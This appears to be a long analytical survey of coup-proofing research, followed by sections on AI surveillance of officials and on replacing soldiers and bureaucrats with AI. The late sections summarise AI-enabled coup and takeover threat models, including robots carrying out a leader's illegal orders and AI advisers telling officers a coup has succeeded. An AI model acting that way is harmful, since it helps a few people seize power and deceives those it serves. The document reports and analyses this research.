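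*Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) describes a larger test of the argument by Pilster and Böhmelt, who studied pairs of attackers and defenders between 1965 and 1999. The more coup-proofed the attacker was relative to the defender, the more men it lost for each defender killed. Talmadge warns that casualty figures can mislead, since an army may lose few men either by fighting well or by surrendering at once.

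A ruler can live with a weak army if he finds another form of protection. According to Sudduth, Brown and colleagues found that coup-proofed states sought to offset their weakness with alliances and weapons of mass destruction. A coup-proofed ruler may also survive a defeat that would bring down someone else, because the disunity that keeps his officers from winning a war also keeps them from punishing him for losing it. In the 1980s Muammar Gaddafi forbade Libya's regular army to form divisions, so his commanders had to assemble them in the field while fighting Chad. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) reports that Libya had far more advanced weapons than Chad and still lost heavily. Gaddafi ruled for more than two decades afterwards.

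### What nobody tells the ruler

When Iran attacked Faw in February 1986, leaders in Baghdad kept expecting the main assault elsewhere. According to Talmadge, this may be partly because commanders at Faw feared punishment and did not report their first losses. Their fear was justified, as Tawfiq's fate showed a few months later. Saddam's harsh punishment of failure also made it harder for him to learn that he was losing.

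The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from what they say about him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). If 5 percent of a ruler's officials criticise him, he can't tell whether they are his only opponents or whether half of his officials oppose him and only one in ten of those dares to speak. If he punishes the critics, he will hear less criticism and know even less about how many opponents he has.

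Wintrobe argues that rulers overpay the people whose support they need. To pay supporters only the minimum, as in selectorate theory, a ruler has to know what would keep each of them loyal. If he can't tell, he has to pay more to be safe.

Fear can also keep rulers ignorant of basic facts. According to Powell, Milton Obote complained that even he did not know the size and composition of the Ugandan army when Idi Amin led it. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials falsely reported huge harvests, and the government collected grain based on those reports. After Mao dismissed his defence minister for criticising the campaign, others had even less reason to tell him the truth.

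Egorov and Sonin argue in their 2026 article that repression makes a ruler's advisers worse over time. If a ruler who has crushed his opponents loses power, his successor has more reason to kill him, because he might return and crush them again. Losing power is therefore more dangerous for him, so he puts loyalty further ahead of ability when he chooses advisers, and their poor advice leads him to make more mistakes. A ruler may start out surrounded by brilliant people and, through a series of choices that each seemed sensible, end up in what Egorov and Sonin call an "informational bubble."

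Egorov and Sonin's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Putin had come to rely on old personal connections and had appointed as many as seven former bodyguards to senior government posts. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported his plan. Egorov and Sonin admit that much of the evidence about his decision is anecdotal. The case also fits their model imperfectly, because the adviser in the model reports on the ruler's domestic vulnerability, whereas Putin needed to know how Ukraine would fight. Democracies also go to war on poor information, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. But the argument explains why even a ruler with a large professional intelligence service might hear little that he doesn't want to hear.

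To get better information, a ruler has to let other people know things that he does not. Egorov and Sonin point out that this is a way of sharing power. A free newspaper can report which governors are stealing, but its editors then gain some influence over whom he dismisses. Francisco Franco brought able technocrats into Spain's government in the late 1950s, after repression had fallen sharply. This is consistent with the theory, since a ruler with less to fear from losing power can risk listening to more capable people.

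### Secret police who do not know whom to arrest

Poor information can also make repression more violent. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Greitens argues that a ruler who mainly fears a coup divides his security services and recruits them from a narrow social group. Rival agencies hide information from one another, and officers from a small minority have few contacts in the rest of society. The services therefore struggle to identify the few people organising against the ruler, and hurt many others instead. Officers may also feel less restraint towards people unlike themselves. A ruler who mainly fears an uprising does better with a single service that recruits widely, which can find opponents early and use less force.

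Greitens compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's government killed and imprisoned many people around 1950, when its security agencies were fragmented and run largely by newcomers from the mainland. Violence declined as Chiang unified the agencies and they built up networks of local informers. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos made his security agencies more fragmented, and killings by the security forces increased.

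The change over time within each country is good evidence, because many of the lasting differences between the countries can't explain it. But the threat to each ruler was also changing. In Taiwan, the early arrests had destroyed much of the communist underground, so the government would probably have killed fewer people later even if it hadn't changed its agencies. Less violence also doesn't necessarily mean less repression, since a secret police that knows what everyone is doing may rarely need to use force.

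The choice of officers may add to the violence. Mattingly cites a study of Argentina's military regime by Scharpf and Gläßel, who found that the least capable officers joined the secret police. These officers had poor career prospects elsewhere, so they depended on the regime and were willing to do work that better officers could avoid.

### Keeping rivals out of the palace

Excluding a rival group from government can prevent a coup but start a civil war. Philip Roessler made this argument about Africa in *The Enemy Within* (2011) and a later book. Suppose a ruler governs with the leaders of another ethnic group, who could overthrow him and whom he could purge. Because of the commitment problem, he may expel them and their followers from government before they can act. They are then too far from power to stage a coup, but they still have experience, contacts and a reason to fight. He also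 loses the people who could have told him what was happening in their home regions.

A ruler may accept this because a coup can remove him overnight, while rebels usually have to fight their way to the capital. As Sudduth reports, Roessler found that purging rivals along with members of their ethnic group made coup attempts less likely in sub-Saharan Africa. One of his main cases is Sudan, where President Omar al-Bashir broke in 1999 with Hassan al-Turabi, the Islamist leader who had helped him to power, and purged Turabi's supporters. Many of them came from Darfur, in the west, and the government lost much of its network there when it removed them. A rebellion broke out in Darfur in 2003, and some of Turabi's former followers helped lead it.

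Powell tested the wider claim that coup-proofing leads to civil conflict, using data on 49 African states between 1970 and 2000. He counted a new conflict when fighting between the government and an armed group killed at least 25 people in a year. He measured coup-proofing by the effective number of ground forces, a measure also used in the disputed research on counterbalancing.

| Effective number of ground forces | Yearly chance of a new civil conflict | Chance over ten years at that rate |
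|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 46% |

The yearly figures are Powell's estimates for an otherwise typical country. Quinlivan's three regimes had an effective number of forces between 1.5 and 2.0, so the step from one force to two is more relevant to regimes like these than the figure for four.

Part of the explanation is that rulers keep their best troops at home. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire had well-trained presidential troops but refused to send them against the rebels who invaded the province of Shaba in the 1970s or those who overthrew him in 1997. His regular forces were so disorganised that the air force bombed its own soldiers. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone gave modern weapons to his paramilitary police and eventually disarmed the army. He retired peacefully, but civil war broke out a few years later under his successor. In his 2012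 dissertation, Powell found that autocrats faced more insurgency when heavy coup-proofing coincided with a high risk of a coup. This is consistent with rulers being too worried about their officers to let them fight rebels properly.

The estimates don't show how many of these conflicts coup-proofing caused. Rulers facing unrest in the provinces may create additional armed forces because they expect trouble. The table also compares countries as if they had the same number of coup attempts, and an attempt raised the odds of a new conflict in the same year more than fivefold. (Some bloody coups count as conflicts themselves.) If additional forces prevented coup attempts, they would also prevent some civil conflicts, though De Bruin found that coup attempts against rulers with such forces were more likely to escalate into war.

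### Wagner's march on Moscow

On June 23, 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin turned the Wagner Group, a mercenary force that the Russian state largely paid for, against Russia's military leaders. His men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without resistance. A column then drove towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft. About 200 kilometres from the capital, Prigozhin called off the march in a deal arranged by President Lukashenko of Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

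Research on parallel forces helps explain why Prigozhin revolted. He had spent months accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, of withholding ammunition from his men. Then the ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by July 1. This would have ended Wagner's independence, so Prigozhin had reason to act before the deadline. The regular army's response also fits Singh's account of coups, since few officers joined Prigozhin and few tried to stop him on the ground.

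But Russia used Wagner to fight abroad while denying involvement, first in Ukraine and then in Syria and Africa. Putin had not built it to guard him against the army. It became large enough to threaten Moscow because Prigozhin recruited tens of thousands of prisoners for the battle of Bakhmut. The National Guard and the Federal Protective Service, which do protect Putin, stayed loyal, but the march ended before they had to fight. Prigozhin also said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not to overthrow Putin. The mutiny is therefore better evidence of the danger of fighting a war with rival armies than of a failure of coup-proofing.

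### Sudan's two armies

Coup-proofing explains more of the war in Sudan. Bashir's government had armed local militias known as the Janjaweed to fight the rebellion in Darfur. In 2013 it organised many of these men into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Bashir later brought the RSF under his own command and used it as a counterweight to the army. The RSF grew rich from gold mining and from sending fighters to Yemen, so it depended less and less on him.

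In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the RSF, the counterweight that was supposed to protect Bashir from a coup, removed him together. In October 2021, the two forces carried out a second coup, this time against the civilians they had been sharing power with. They then fell out over a plan to merge the RSF into the army, which the army wanted to complete in two years and Hemedti in ten. Because of the commitment problem, neither could rely on the other to honour the deal. On April 15, 2023, fighting broke out in Khartoum, and the war has since driven more than ten million people from their homes.

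If Bashir had not feared his own army, Sudan would probably not have had a second army strong enough to fight it for the country. His coup-proofing does not explain why the two forces could first cooperate in two coups, or why the war began four years after he fell. The plan to merge them strongly influenced when it began. Hemedti's gold and foreign backing help explain how the RSF could keep fighting for so long, since a force funded only by the president would have been far weaker after losing him.

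### The collapse of Assad's army

On November 27, 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked government forces in northwestern Syria. They took Aleppo within days, then Hama and Homs, and entered Damascus on December 8. Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. He had ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers four days earlier, but soldiers across the country took off their uniforms and went home.

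Bashar al-Assad's army had many of the weaknesses that Talmadge describes. Officers rose through loyalty and connections, and many used their posts to make money. His father, Hafez, had set up rival security agencies to watch one another, and years of war added more of them, along with militias. A ruler can prevent a coup by making a few thousand officers dependent on him, but he needs many more people to hold a city. Assad's conscripts earned very little and had no share in the privileges that kept their commanders loyal.

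But the same army had survived since 2011, so its structure can't explain why it collapsed when it did. Russian aircraft, Iranian advisers and fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had made up for its weakness, as Brown and colleagues would expect. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah. When the rebels attacked, none of Assad's allies sent enough help. The rebels were also much better organised than in the early years of the war.

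No general overthrew Assad in his 24 years in power, so his defences against a coup worked. Those defences may also have left his officers worse off when his regime fell. A quick coup might have let some of them bargain with the rebels for their posts or their safety. But the officers had spent their careers watching one another, which made a coup hard to organise, and they deserted him separately instead.

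## Using AI to watch officials and officers

Assad's officers watched one another, but any of them could lie about what they saw. An informant may protect a friend, invent a plot to ruin a rival or, like the Iraqi security chief Nazim Kzar in 1973, lead a plot himself. Gunitsky and Schneier argue in *The AI Autocrat* (2026) that AI could let dictators check on their subordinates while depending less on informants.

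Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Schneier, a security technologist, see two ways AI might free a ruler from the loyalty-competence trade-off, by monitoring his subordinates or by replacing them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, gives the example of software that flags a change in a local official's spending or meeting schedule. An informant who noticed the same change might have his own reasons for reporting it or keeping quiet. In a separate academic paper, Gunitsky calls this use of AI "agency alignment via monitoring".

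If a ruler can detect betrayal more easily, he can risk appointing abler people. In the earlier example of a ruler and his adviser, an able adviser did best by hiding danger, so the ruler chose a mediocre one and ran a 6 percent risk of falling each year. Now suppose software exposes 40 percent of lies in time for the ruler to save himself. The able adviser then does better by telling the truth, so the ruler can appoint him and cut the yearly risk to 1 percent.

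False accusations make the software less effective at keeping advisers honest. If it wrongly accused an honest adviser one year in ten, it would have to expose 46 percent of lies to keep him honest. If it wrongly accused him every other year, it would have to expose 70 percent, because honesty would no longer be much safer than betrayal.

### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies built a system to monitor Chinese officials, which its researchers called Zero Trust. According to Chen (2019), in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, it could search more than 150 protected government databases and map an official's relatives and friends. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in the name of anyone close to him. It then estimated the probability of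 corruption and alerted the authorities if it exceeded a set threshold.

Between 2012 and early 2019 the system caught 8,721 government employees in embezzlement, nepotism and other misconduct. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. A disciplinary official told Chen that the aim was to "save them" at an early stage of corruption. Selectorate theory suggests another reason for leniency. Permission to be corrupt is one of the private goods a ruler gives his supporters, so punishing every theft would reduce their rewards. He may gain more by keeping the evidence and using it only against those who become disloyal.

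Zero Trust never covered the people who could have removed Xi Jinping. It ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of China's administrative area, most of them poor and far from the centres of power. One researcher said this was to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful bureaucrats. Even so, officials in one county handed over data only under pressure, and some questioned whether any law allowed a computer to search such records. By February 2019 the city of Huaihua and two counties, all in Hunan province, had shut the system down.

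Gunitsky thinks Zero Trust probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. This is plausible, but the evidence about their motives comes largely from unnamed researchers on the project, and the local governments did not comment. The results also give no sign that the system was far more effective than ordinary inspectors. The party disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide over roughly the same period. Zero Trust covered about 1 percent of the country and produced about 0.6 percent as many cases. The comparison is rough, since poor counties may have fewer officials to catch.

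### Later systems

The Chinese authorities kept pursuing the idea. NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding* reports that in February 2026 eight government agencies issued guidelines for using AI to check public tenders and supervise the committees that judge bids. Zhejiang province already had such a system, and it had led investigators to Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets and took bribes from bidders. Xiong's *The Sword That Cuts Inward* describes the lighting contract that exposed him. Twenty-six companies bid for it, and the winner scored far above the average without any obvious advantage in qualifications or technical ability.

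Xiong, who admires the Zhejiang system, writes that its builders used more than 1,000 past corruption cases to create over 2,900 models of suspicious behaviour. It connects 153 government systems and has produced 198,000 red alerts, of which 73 percent proved correct. That would mean about 145,000 real problems, but Xiong doesn't explain what counts as verification, and some may have been minor irregularities.

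AI has made some investigations much faster. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, traced a bribery network through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, work that would have taken people three months. But people still follow up the leads, and the authorities want informants too. Hunan, where three local governments shut down Zero Trust, pays up to 100,000 yuan per case for information that proves correct, according to the International Bar Association's *Enhanced enforcement against bid rigging in China*.

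### From theft to disloyalty

The only sign of disloyalty may be work that an official did slowly or not at all, whereas corruption usually leaves something to check, such as a payment, a house or a rigged tender. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what officials want or do. AI threatens this protection by merging and analysing records that used to be kept in separate systems, which lets leaders find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

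Suppose an official takes three weeks over an order to close a newspaper. His superior can't tell whether he objects to the order or is just slow. If software compares all his files and finds that he handles everything else in three days, he can no longer pass the delay off as ordinary slowness. The software might also find that he telephoned the newspaper's lawyer. Both facts were already in government databases, but nobody had put them together.

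Such monitoring could matter a great deal in a crisis. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, many soldiers and police carried out his orders half-heartedly. Chen reports that the Chinese province of Guizhou has a system that tracks every police officer's movements live. A ruler with such a system for his army could see which units had stopped moving and replace their commanders, though he would still have to guess whether a commander was disobeying or merely delayed.

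Much less public evidence exists about monitoring soldiers' loyalty than about monitoring civilian corruption. RSIS describes the use of AI against corruption and the purge of senior Chinese officers as parts of the same campaign, but doesn't report that software identified any of the officers. But corruption is a common charge against generals who fall from favour, so a system that finds corruption can supply the grounds for a purge even if it can't detect disloyalty.

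### Rare plotters and false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, raise the main objection to the idea that AI can find a ruler's enemies. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With a low threshold it flags many innocent people, and with a high one it misses real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and argue that better technology cannot remove it because real threats are so rare.

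In their example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it classifies 99 percent of both threats and innocents correctly, it finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. The police would have to investigate about a thousand people for each real threat.

Screening works better when a ruler limits it to the people able to overthrow him. Suppose five of his 500 senior officers are plotting.

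| People screened | Real threats | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 citizens | 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 500 senior officers, with a plot | 5 | about 5 | about 5 | 50% |
| 500 senior officers, no plot | 0 | 0 | about 5 | 0% |

The ruler can investigate ten officers, so the system is far more useful inside the palace than outside it. But he doesn't know whether there is a plot. If five officers plot in one year out of ten, and he screens all 500 every year, he will get about five true alarms and fifty false ones over the decade, so only 9 percent of the alarms will be true. He might notice a year with ten alarms instead of five, but there would be ten or more false alarms in about one in thirty years without a plot.

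Bid-rigging is much more common than plotting, which also helps explain why the Zhejiang system could do so well. If just under 3 percent of the cases screened were corrupt, 73 percent of the alerts from a system with 99 percent accuracy would be correct.

An accuracy of 99 percent is also a generous assumption for coup plots. Zhejiang had more than 1,000 corruption cases to train on, whereas the Cline Center's worldwide list has only 281 conspiracies. Since governments sometimes invent plots, a model trained on those conspiracies would partly learn whom rulers tend to accuse. Testing the system is just as hard. A system that detects only 55 percent of plotters would still catch all five members of a conspiracy about one time in twenty, which might convince the ruler that it never fails.

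Language models may reduce the need for past cases, because they can pick out a conversation about seizing the palace from an officer's messages without hundreds of earlier plots to learn from. Governments already use language models to watch the public. In *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Sabin (2026) reports that Anthropic, an American AI company, has described several cases of governments using its Claude models for surveillance.

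Plotters can respond by not writing anything down. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people who know what a system detects change their behaviour, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Generals also meet constantly for legitimate reasons, so a model that flags unusual meetings may not flag two division commanders who have lunch together every week.

But these precautions make a coup harder to organise, so monitoring can help a ruler even if it seldom catches anyone. If surveillance raises each plotter's chance of giving the plot away from the 3 percent in the earlier example to 10 percent, the chance that ten people can keep it secret falls from 74 to 35 percent. Officers who believe surveillance is this effective will be slower to sound out their colleagues, even if it isn't.

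Anastasopoulos and Lian call this reliance on an exaggerated reputation the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Feng Jiang later said he had worried about the data his scheme would leave behind, but he took the bribes anyway. Senior officers should be harder to bluff than citizens, because some of them command the services that run the surveillance and know how often it fails.

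### Acting on an alarm

A ruler who receives an alarm about a general must weigh the danger of ignoring it against the danger of acting on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ignoring a real plotter gives the ruler a 50 percent chance of losing power, while moving against any general, guilty or innocent, has a 10 percent chance of provoking a successful coup. If half of all alarms are true, ignoring one carries a 25 percent risk, so acting is safer. If only 9 percent are true, ignoring one carries a 4.5 percent risk, less than half the risk of acting.

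The dictator could order a second check before acting. A separate test with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would clear almost all the innocent officers. But the obvious people to conduct it are the security officers whose own interests made software attractive. A general who hears about the inquiry may also attempt a coup before it ends, especially if troops still support him, as they did Musharraf when Sharif dismissed him. Quietly transferring a general is safer than arresting him, though if he is frightened he may see a transfer as a warning too.

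A ruler can reverse mistakes about citizens more easily than mistakes about officials or officers. He can hardly apologise to a general he has wrongly accused of treason and return him to his command. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how China enforced strict covid controls for almost three years, then loosened them abruptly in December 2022 after protests in many cities. They call such swings "threshold whiplash". In that case, the government could reverse course by no longer confining people to their homes and by changing its propaganda.

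With yearly screening and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a loyal officer has an 18 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a twenty-year career, assuming the errors are independent. If an alarm can end his career or his life, loyalty no longer makes him safe. Officers who share this fear have a reason to oppose the system together, as officials opposed Zero Trust, and they have better means of doing so than the officials had.

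A ruler can reduce this danger by treating alarms only as leads, as Chinese inspectors say they do. That requires investigators he trusts, and it helps if they can start from a suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at confirming things about a known person than at picking dangerous people out of a crowd. Investigators of Li Yong, a former general manager of China's state offshore oil company, analysed decades of work records and personal connections to trace corrupt dealings abroad, according to Yang (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*.

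Rival security agencies could provide a further check, but only if their systems are separate. In the earlier example, three agencies working separately had an 87.5 percent chance of discovering a plot. If all three rely on the same software, they may all miss the same plots, and the chance falls back to the 50 percent of a single agency. (The engineers who maintain that software could also alter its alerts.)

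### When software repeats the ruler's mistakes

Monitoring can also make a ruler more confident in false beliefs. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can weaken autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

Suppose a ruler distrusts officers from the north. He has 200 northern officers and 800 others, and 10 percent of each group are corrupt. His inspectors investigate half of the northerners and find ten corrupt officers. They investigate only 5 percent of the others and find four. The records now show corruption among 5 percent of northern officers and 0.5 percent of the rest, so a model trained on them will rate a northerner as ten times as risky. If the ruler then sends even more inspectors after northerners, the next set of records will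 seem to confirm his suspicion.

Repression also makes an AI's data less reliable. Research on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), tested this with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI identified material to censor, because people had learned to hide what they thought. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people revealed their real views, and more data did not easily fix the problem. The experiment concerned censorship of the public, but officers have at least as much reason to hide their views, and the ruler most needs to know them in a crisis.

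This is a new form of Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma, and officials can make it worse. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and to inflate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Officials may also use the system for their own purposes. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Officials with that kind of control might also be able to make a rival look disloyal.

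AI is more useful for detecting lies about physical facts. Zero Trust could compare reports from several sources and use satellite images to check whether a village had received the road that the government paid for. With similar tools, Mao's government could have exposed the false harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward, if somebody had dared to show him the results. However, satellite images can't show whether a general would defend the ruler in a coup.

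The broader evidence on surveillance is mixed. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) notes that recorded acts of dissent in China have continued to rise despite some of the world's most advanced digital surveillance. There might have been many more without it, so this doesn't show that the surveillance failed. The paper also emphasises that the Communist Party's control still depends on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police.

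A ruler with correct information still needs people to act on it. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because the men who carry out a regime's orders can still shirk, defect or disobey. If software correctly identifies a general who is planning a coup, the ruler still has to send armed men to arrest him.

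## Using AI to replace soldiers, police and officials

If a ruler could use machines to arrest a disloyal general, he would not have to find armed men he trusts to do it. Gunitsky calls this second use of AI "agency alignment via substitution". If it worked, a ruler could have a capable state without capable subordinates who might turn on him. An AI system has no family ties to the opposition and no ambition to rule, although the people who build and run it might have either.

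### An obedient workforce

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out the argument in detail. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. The paper covers presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies as well as dictators, and concludes that one person might be able to seize power even in an established democracy. Its argument about replacing subordinates has four premises.

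| Premise | How far it holds in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leaders need people to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse | Fully |
| AI could do these people's work | Partly for office work, much less for physical force |
| AI could obey one leader and nobody else | Partly: military systems follow their operators' instructions, but some commercial models refuse some requests |
| Governments and armies would rely on such AI | A few governments plan to for office work |

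The first premise is the dependence that la Boétie and Hume described. This dependence also protects democracies. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Some also resist a president who attempts a coup, as in South Korea in 2024.

The second premise mostly concerns future systems. Forethought is referring to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

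Forethought doesn't expect AI to obey one leader by default, because many people will want military systems to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to demand that robots obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders. A dictator would meet less resistance than a president to having robots trained to obey him, since he has no independent court or legislature to object.

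The fourth premise doesn't require a fully automated army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene.

Replacing soldiers with copies of one AI model would also remove much of the uncertainty that decides coups. In Singh's account, each officer tries to guess what the others will do. Copies of the same model with the same instructions would mostly make the same choice, so a leader who knew that one would obey could count on the rest. If human officers all relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could influence them in a similar way, by having every copy tell them that a coup had broad support and had already succeeded. Turkey's coup plotters tried to create that impression in 2016 by using a frightened newsreader.

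A leader who takes power with human help could later replace his helpers with AI, which gives them a reason not to help him. In Myerson's model, a ruler pays his captain only because he expects to need him again. A captain who expects robots to replace him next year therefore can't rely on any promise the ruler makes.

A ruler could be in danger while he is replacing his generals. Suppose the generals have a 60 percent chance of removing him today and expect a 10 percent chance once robots guard the palace. Sudduth's model of purges implies that they should strike before the robots arrive. He would do better to start when the generals are disorganised, or to describe the robots as a defence against a foreign enemy.

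### Presenters and clerks

Propaganda is the easiest of these jobs to automate, because a presenter only has to appear on a screen. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist. Gunitsky quotes her as saying that they need no salary or insurance and "won't get arrested". He adds that they won't protest on air, unlike Marina Ovsyannikova, who interrupted a Russian news programme with an anti-war sign shortly after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But Ovsyannikova was an editor, so a generated presenter would not have stopped her. To prevent such protests, RT would also have to replace the people behind the camera.

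AI also does some of the censors' work. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes Chinese censorship as now enabled by powerful AI systems. Anastasopoulos and Lian report, however, that Chinese rules for generative AI require people to review politically sensitive functions. They explain that a government might hesitate to remove these reviewers because a system acting alone across a whole country turns a small error rate into thousands of mistakes. But if people have to check the system's decisions, alerts pile up and much of the speed is lost.

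Joshi (2026) writes in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can go through private messages, bank records and drone footage. As advanced models become cheaper to run, poorer governments can afford this too. A ruler may then need fewer secret police analysts, though he still needs officers to question and detain people.

The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious plans to automate office work. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the agents are meant for "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt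 them.

The first four agents followed in May. They handle procurement, tax auditing, technical support and "customer happiness", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*. In June the government announced 90-day sprints in which 50 federal bodies would develop their own agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a full strategy in late November and that the government named 17 companies and other partners two days later. The strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half.

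These targets don't show how much work the agents do now, and moving half of all operations to AI doesn't mean removing half of the officials. The government promises to train 80,000 federal employees to use AI, and its announcements don't mention job cuts. One of its stated principles is "human leads, AI enables". Russia's digital development minister went further at a forum in Moscow in 2025, saying that AI could take over the work of half of officials or "maybe slightly more". He was describing what AI could do, and Gunitsky doesn't report that Russia has done it.

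Even partial automation could weaken officials' ability to obstruct a leader. Suppose an order to cancel the licences of an opponent's businesses has to pass through five officials, and each has a 10 percent chance of leaking or delaying it. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent. If AI agents take over three of the five jobs, that chance falls to 19 percent.

Cheap AI labour would also let leaders use powers they already have. Forethought observes that governments often don't fully enforce laws because they lack the staff. With enough AI inspectors, a president could have every opponent's taxes and permits checked while leaving his friends alone, and each check might be legal. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that AI policing can also weaken checks on executive power, and notes that such systems are spreading in American cities.

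Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". One practical difficulty is that somebody has to decide what AI agents should do when two orders conflict or a case fits no rule, and that person has some of an official's power even without the title.

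A ruler who automates his television presenters and tax auditors replaces people who were never likely to overthrow him. Among soldiers, police and officials, soldiers pose the greatest threat to him and are the hardest to replace.

### Drones and their crews

Armed drones already do some of the work of soldiers, but they still need people. According to Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), drones in service today mostly have human pilots and use AI only for narrow tasks. Somebody has to switch on a small drone before it can fly, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults.

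Ground robots also depend on operators. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. But the brigade's soldiers controlled the machines from a distance, and they could still have refused to take part.

Steckler, who once commanded an American military company with attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones, doubts that AI could seize military power. He is arguing against the idea that a rogue AI would overthrow governments for its own purposes, but his argument also bears on human leaders. Davidson and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 blog post about their work, that the danger of a superhuman AI seizing power for itself is similar to the danger of it seizing power for a small group that controls it.

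In Steckler's account, an AI would have to take over existing weapons, manufacture its own or persuade armies not to fight. The United States has more than two million troops. Most of their equipment is physically guarded, operated by people and disconnected from the internet, so an AI that controlled the whole internet could not disable it.

Armies also replace equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler accepts that a powerful enough AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them.

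Some of these obstacles matter less to a ruler than to a rogue AI. His government already owns an arsenal, so he doesn't have to break into one, and he can order his officials to buy autonomous weapons. He also doesn't need to automate a force as large as the American military because, as Quinlivan showed, a palace guard only has to defeat the disloyal units nearby.

A dictator may not need to remove every human from his guard. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population of roughly 22 million in 1998. If the tribe had the same share of men aged 20 to 39 as Syria, it could supply only about 2,500 men of that age, far too few for the Republican Guard's six divisions. If drones had allowed 2,500 men to do the work of a much larger force, Saddam could have filled the whole guard with relatives and neighbours. However, each man would then have been harder to replace,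 and relatives can defect, as Saddam's sons-in-law did.

The need for human crews may also be temporary. Forethought expects competition between armies to push them towards autonomous weapons, especially once AI speeds up military research. A war or the threat of one could lead them to deploy these weapons before testing them properly. Forethought also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. But robots would still need major technical advances before they could match people at every physical task.

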